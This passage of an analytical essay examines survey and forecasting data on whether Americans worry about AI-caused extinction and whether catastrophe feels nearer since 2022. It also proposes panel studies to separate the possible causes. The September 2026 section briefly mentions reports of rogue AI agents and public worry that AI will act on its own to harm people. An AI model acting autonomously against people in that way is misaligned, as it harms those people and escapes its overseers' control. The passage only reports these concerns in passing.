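People may worry little about extinction from AI because they are already worried about prices, war and jobs. To explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Some early evidence supported this idea, including signs that concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008.

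The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test because it was a large new worry that arrived suddenly. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", ratings fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale.

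In June 2020, while the UK was still under fairly strict lockdown, 55% said climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% said COVID-19 was. These questions measured how serious people thought the threats were, which is not quite the same as worry. Youth climate strikes and widely reported wildfires in Australia during the period could also have offset a fall in concern.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Evensen and colleagues found a similar fall in attention on Twitter, where the share of UK tweets containing "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the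 following months. Tweets containing "covid" were only 1.5% of the total, so they could not have cut the climate share by more than half just by increasing the total.

War does not seem to reduce people's worry about other threats either. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians by telephone in autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. People whose lives had changed a great deal but not completely did not differ significantly from the least affected group, so the result may partly reflect a habit of choosing the most extreme answer to every question. There was also no comparable survey from before the war.

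Other studies that Błaszczyk and Dyczek review had mixed results. During the pandemic, concern about climate change fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. On balance, the evidence does not support the idea that people have a fixed total amount of worry. The evidence on AI does not support it either. People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about the others, and in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

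Limited attention is a more likely reason for AI's low ranking. A woman who has just paid an unexpectedly high electricity bill may name inflation as the country's most important problem, even if she would express considerable worry about extinction from AI when asked directly. This would explain why AI ranks low when people have to name threats themselves. It explains less well why few Americans chose AI from a list as the most likely cause of extinction, since the list reminded them of AI.

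### Reluctance to pay now

Reducing the risk from AI could mean higher taxes or slower medical progress today. Present bias could make people oppose such sacrifices. If so, their support for reducing the risk should fall as the personal sacrifice grows and recover when the sacrifice is postponed.

This explains inaction better than it explains low rankings, because even someone unwilling to give up anything could tell a pollster that AI is a top threat. The Americans who wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction were willing in principle, though nobody asked how much of their own income they would contribute. People also do less than they say they will. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment on AI and jobs, far fewer participants signed a petition than had said they would.

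Cost could still affect rankings that involve a budget. Coleman and colleagues asked people to divide limited resources between extinction prevention and current issues such as healthcare. A participant who expects to need surgery soon has a personal reason to favour healthcare, even if she thinks extinction would be far worse.

### Which explanations survive

The most plausible reasons for AI's low priority remain a low perceived chance of catastrophe, limited attention, and weakly held beliefs about when AGI will arrive. People may also expect a long gap between AGI and any catastrophe, but this has hardly been tested. Discounting is unlikely to explain much for people who expect a catastrophe within a few decades, and reluctance to pay mainly explains why worried people do not act. Several of these explanations could apply to the same person.

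To separate them, researchers would have to ask the same people a series of questions, starting with an open one about the greatest threats so that the later questions couldn't prompt people to answer AI.

| Explanation | What researchers could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting of future lives | Describe a 5% chance of the same number of deaths in either 2035 or 2135 | Lower priority for 2135, even among people who accept the stated chance |
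| Low chance of catastrophe | Ask how likely catastrophe is if AGI arrives, using two answer formats | Low estimates in both formats from people who rank AI low |
| Long gap after AGI | Ask when a catastrophe would happen if AGI caused one | Dates many decades after AGI |
| Weakly held dates | Ask for AGI's date again a month later | Higher priority among those who repeat an early date and fear AGI |
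| Limited attention | Compare threats people name unprompted with their worry about a list of threats | High worry about AI among people who did not name it |
| Reluctance to pay | Vary the personal cost of a safety measure and when it starts | Less support when the cost is high and immediate |

ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project, begun in May 2025, that will use nationally representative surveys and experiments to study what people believe about human extinction and the disasters that could cause it. The project would also need to include a question about when respondents expect AGI to show whether those who expect it sooner give AI catastrophe higher priority.

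## Whether AI catastrophe has come to feel nearer since 2022

No pollster seems to have tracked how near an AI catastrophe feels to people or when they expect one, so there is no direct support for the claim that it feels nearer than it did in 2022. Americans are more concerned about AI in general than they were in 2022, but the share who are concerned that AI will end the human race was about the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023. The argument is that people are more worried because catastrophe feels nearer, but the news and more negative views of AI in general could explain the rises in worry at least as well as an expectation that AGI will arrive sooner.

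Our World in Data, a website that charts long-term trends, points out that comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare. Two polls that word a question differently cannot show a trend, so the few questions that pollsters have repeated word for word matter most here.

### Worry before and after ChatGPT

Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 1,005 Americans in April 2015 and 805 in January 2023 how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

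| Answer | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

The share who were at least somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points for the 2023 survey. If the 2015 survey was about as precise for its sample size, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

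The second survey took place two months after ChatGPT's release, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. But nearly eight years separate the surveys, so much of the rise may have come before ChatGPT existed. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. If news about ChatGPT had caused the rise, one would expect those who had heard a lot to worry more.

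Monmouth's results support the argument in one way, because other kinds of pessimism about AI barely changed. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and the share who thought thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Americans seem to have become more afraid for human existence in particular. They may have come to believe that dangerous AI was closer, or that AI was more dangerous whenever it came.

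Almost every year, Pew Research Center has asked the broader question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the results.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
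| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost the whole rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Concern then stayed level for three years, while AI improved greatly and the wait for an AGI expected in 2028 fell from five years to two. If the shrinking wait were making people more concerned, the figure should have kept rising. Pew's question could miss some increase in concern, because someone whose mild concern turns into fear gives the same answer both times. The question is also about AI in daily life, which for most people probably means chatbots and customer service lines rather than extinction.

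### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

The best evidence on catastrophe comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
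| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The figure for late 2024 comes from the trade site MarketingProfs, and the others come from YouGov's own pages, including *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and the full results of YouGov (2026). With samples of about 1,100, a difference between two results is unlikely to be chance if it is at least roughly 5.5 points, so the fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% are probably real. The difference between 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2026 is small enough to be chance.

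YouGov's two polls of April 2023 both gave a result of 46%, even though YouGov changed the questionnaire between them to check whether it had frightened people into their answers. In the larger poll, respondents had just read about an open letter that called for a pause in AI development and warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the smaller one, the letter came later, AI was one of nine possible causes of extinction, and respondents could say it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which 10% did.

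Concern fell by ten points over the first half of the period from 2023 to 2026. If a shorter wait were the only influence, concern would have risen modestly and steadily. Under the hyperbolic formula with *k* at 0.1, someone who expects a catastrophe in 2028 would have given it a weight of 0.67 in 2023 and 0.83 in 2026, an increase of 25%. The open letter may have pushed the April 2023 figure unusually high, and concern may have been climbing from a lower starting point. YouGov did not ask the question before April 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

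The share of people who were unsure rose from 11% in November 2023 to 18% in spring 2026, while the share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% to 38%. Among those who gave an opinion, the concerned share therefore rose from 48% to 54%. This may be a small real increase, or it may reflect differences between the surveys. The 2026 question came at the end of a long questionnaire about AI, where tired respondents may have chosen "not sure" more readily.

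### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI within about two weeks in September 2026, after reports of rogue AI agents and calls by company leaders for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll by Public First for the news outlet Politico. Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, which runs polls for the Associated Press, released its results in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

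| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, national poll of adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

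In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Quinnipiac's total of 73% is 28 points above YouGov's 45% from the spring, but worry did not necessarily rise that much in six months. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and a person can easily agree with that while doubting that AI *will* end the human race. About 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, while 18% of YouGov's said they were not sure. Excluding these people from both polls reduces the gap to 20 points (74% against 54%). Either the difference in wording or the events of the summer could explain all of the remaining gap.

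Polls that asked similar questions before and during September show little sign of a sudden change. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) reports 71% from a similar question in May. The answer options differed, so these three figures do not form a trend, but most Americans clearly thought AI was moving too fast well before September.

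Fear of catastrophe could still have risen sharply while these broader attitudes stayed the same. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. The simplest way to find out whether the September warnings had an effect would be to repeat the question about the end of the human race in its old wording.

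Many people who fear for human survival may also not have AGI in mind. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A terrorist might use today's AI to help design a virus, so people in the larger group could be very worried about survival without having an opinion about when AGI will arrive.

### Questions that mention a date

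A rise in worry about catastrophe would not show that catastrophe feels nearer. Someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity in 2030 and someone who thinks it will do so in 2200 could both tell Politico's pollster that the risk is "significant". Monmouth and Politico asked about what might "eventually" happen, and YouGov and Quinnipiac set no time limit.

No pollster seems to have asked the public when they expect an AI catastrophe, or whether they expect one in their lifetime. Rethink Priorities came closest in April 2023, when it asked separately about extinction from AI within 10 years and within 50 years. In its second poll that month, YouGov asked similar questions about extinction from any cause, and 18% of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, and 51% within a thousand years.

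Repeating such pairs of questions would help distinguish a belief that catastrophe is nearer from a belief that AI is more dangerous. If people now expect the same catastrophe sooner, the ten-year figure should rise while the figure for the longest period stays about the same. If they now see AI as more dangerous in general, both figures should rise.

If the rational reading is right, an earlier date will matter most to older people. Polls from early 2023 gave conflicting results on which age groups worried most, so they offer little evidence either way.

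| Poll | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 46% worried (18–34) | 61% worried (55 and over) |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 60% concerned (under 30) | 30% concerned (65 and over) |

Monmouth telephoned a random sample, whereas YouGov surveyed members of its online panel, and young people who join such a panel may be unusual. The open letter also came out between the two polls. Neither explanation seems large enough to reverse the pattern, so it would be unwise to use either poll to judge how age affects fear of extinction. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults' concern about AI in daily life has kept climbing. That does not fit the prediction about older people, but job prospects could easily explain it.

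YouGov's spring 2026 poll offers indirect evidence on whether AI catastrophe feels nearer. Respondents compared AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, now and in ten years. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than people.

| Task | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
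| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

For most of these tasks, people expected AI to improve very little in ten years. There was no task at which a majority expected it to surpass professionals by 2036. Yet 45% of the same sample were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually. Many must therefore have been concerned about extinction without expecting AI to outperform professionals at all these tasks soon. Some may have rated AI low because they dislike it. For example, a person who hates AI-written novels may refuse to call them "better" however good they become.

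Voters' political priorities also suggest that AI catastrophe does not feel close to most of them. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only about 2% of voters both said this and ranked AI among their top two issues. People who felt that extinction was only a few years away would surely be more likely to rank AI near the top, although limited attention and weakly held beliefs could produce this result even if extinction felt close.

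### Forecasters after ChatGPT

One group, forecasters on Metaculus, changed their predicted dates for both AGI and catastrophe after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) collects their forecasts from that month and from 20 July 2023.

| Median or combined forecast | November 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
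| Chance that a machine matches human intelligence by 2040 | 60% | 92% |
| Date of an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century | July 2050 | August 2038 |
| Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | 14.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Chance of solving alignment before weak AGI arrives | 10% | 5% |

In under nine months, forecasters' estimate of the wait for a catastrophe fell from almost 28 years to about 15. Because the estimate assumed that a catastrophe would occur, the drop does not mean that they thought one more likely. Other answers suggest that they came to see AI as more threatening. Until September 2022, they gave a 20–30% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would come from AI, and after that they gave a 30–50% chance.

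These forecasters' reasoning largely fits the rational reading of the argument. An earlier AGI leaves less time for alignment work, and they halved the probability they gave to that work being finished first. But part of the change may reflect new participants. The catastrophe question had 93 forecasters in November and 121 in July, and people who joined because ChatGPT had impressed them probably expected events to move fast.

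Mandel also argued that experts and the public agree that AI is a pressing existential risk, but he had no figures showing how the public's view had changed. He relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. Graduates gave far lower answers in the "1 in X" format, which suggests that this agreement may depend heavily on asking for percentages. Mandel wrote that the basis for the agreement was unclear.

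Metaculus users don't represent the public well. They choose to follow these questions, the site scores their predictions, and they can revise a forecast whenever news breaks. Most survey respondents give a date once and probably don't think about it again. The American public's dates also had less room to move earlier, because they were already early before ChatGPT.

Mandel's figures now describe a brief period more than three years ago. Forecasters have since stopped moving their AGI dates earlier, and by early 2026 the Metaculus median had moved slightly later. Their big shift toward earlier dates coincided with the jump in Pew's figures, as we would expect if the argument were right. But the release of ChatGPT, the open letters and a surge in AI news came in the same months and could also explain the jump.

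### Other explanations for the rise in worry

The open letters of 2023 cannot explain Monmouth's result, because Monmouth finished interviewing in January and the first letter appeared in March. ChatGPT might explain part of it, but not necessarily by making AGI seem close. In the same survey, 78% said it would be bad if AI wrote news articles, and 65% thought it very likely that students would use programs like ChatGPT to cheat. People who think poorly of AI for such reasons may give gloomier answers to every question about it, including one about human existence.

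The letters fit YouGov's figures better. Concern about extinction was high in April 2023, just after the first letter, and ten points lower by the end of 2024. News coverage fades, and worry caused by it should fade too. A change in when people expect AGI would not fade in the same way, unless they forgot the date or decided that AI progress was slower than they had thought.

The rise in 2025 needs a different explanation. YouGov (2025) reports several measures from March and June of that year, and the 2026 poll repeated them.

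| Answer | March 2025 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be negative | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| Very concerned about deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Very concerned about dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Very concerned about loss of creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |

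All these measures rose by five to seven points in three months and then stayed roughly level. An unusually anxious sample in June could have produced the rise, but respondents in 2026 gave similar answers. Concern about extinction therefore seems to have grown as part of a general turn against AI. Expecting AGI sooner would give people no obvious reason to worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. It could have contributed to the broader mood, but these data provide no evidence that it did.

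Workers' fear of losing their own jobs does not explain the rise in 2025 either. The share of American workers who were concerned that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

Americans have since become much more pessimistic about jobs in general, but not noticeably more worried about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Concern about extinction rose by only two points between YouGov's polls of June 2025 and spring 2026, which is within the margin of error.

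The effect of the 2026 warnings is harder to assess because no one seems to have published answers to the same extinction question from before and after them. Their audience was probably receptive. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. A warning can also affect worry by changing when people expect AGI. Someone who hears a chief executive call for a slowdown may conclude that AGI is close, in which case both the warning and the earlier date cause her worry.

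Politics may also matter. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. President Trump has played down fears about AI and opposed a slowdown, and people often adopt the views of politicians they support. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive cannot explain this gap unless Democrats also expect it sooner than Republicans do.

Films can help people picture an AI catastrophe without a forecast of when it might happen. Ron Theusch, the truck driver whose main concern was job loss, also brought up *The Terminator* in the interview, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He described it as a film in which robots came back and killed everybody, and said that people relate to it. The film came out in 1984, so it cannot explain why catastrophe might have come to feel nearer since 2022.

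### What would tell the causes apart

A shorter wait for AGI would affect worry in ways that the other causes would not.

| | Shorter wait for AGI | News and warnings | General unease about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After news coverage dies down | Worry stays high or keeps growing | Worry falls back | Worry changes with people's experience of AI |
| Chance of catastrophe within ten years, compared with ever | The ten-year estimate rises more | Both may rise | Neither has to rise |
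| Who becomes more worried | People who moved their date earlier and think AGI is dangerous | People who followed the news | People who came to dislike AI |
| Worry about deepfakes and similar harms | Little change | Depends on the news | Rises together with worry about catastrophe |

Separate polls of different people can test only some of these predictions. To find out who became more worried, researchers have to interview the same people more than once. Panels that could do this already exist. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 US adults about AI in June and July 2026, and it had interviewed 1,241 of them a few months earlier. In every wave, such a panel would need to ask its members:

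- when, if ever, they expect human-level AI;
- how likely an AI catastrophe is within ten years, within their lifetime, and at any time if AGI arrives;
- how near or far away such a catastrophe feels;
- how much they worry about catastrophe, and how much about a present harm such as deepfakes;
- what they have recently heard about AI, and whether it has affected their own work.

Surveys should ask how near a catastrophe feels separately from when people expect AGI, because a person can change her expected date without feeling any differently. Three or more survey waves would also show whether people change their dates before or after they become more worried. If worry usually changed first, anxious people would probably be adjusting their dates to match their mood.

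Unreliable answers would be a bigger problem here than in a single survey, because random error affects both of the answers that researchers subtract to measure a change. If answers vary equally in both waves, the standard formula is

reliability of a change = (reliability of one answer − correlation between waves) / (1 − correlation between waves).

If the reliabilities are 0.4 for dates and 0.7 for worry, as assumed earlier, and people's true views in the two waves correlate at 0.8, the observed answers would correlate at 0.32 for dates and 0.56 for worry. The reliability of a change between waves would then be only 0.12 for dates and 0.32 for worry. A true correlation of 0.4 between coming to expect AGI sooner and becoming more worried would appear as about 0.08, which researchers would detect roughly three times in four with a panel of 1,241 people. Asking for the date in two different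 ways and averaging the answers would raise the observed correlation to about 0.10 and the chance of detecting it to about 95%.
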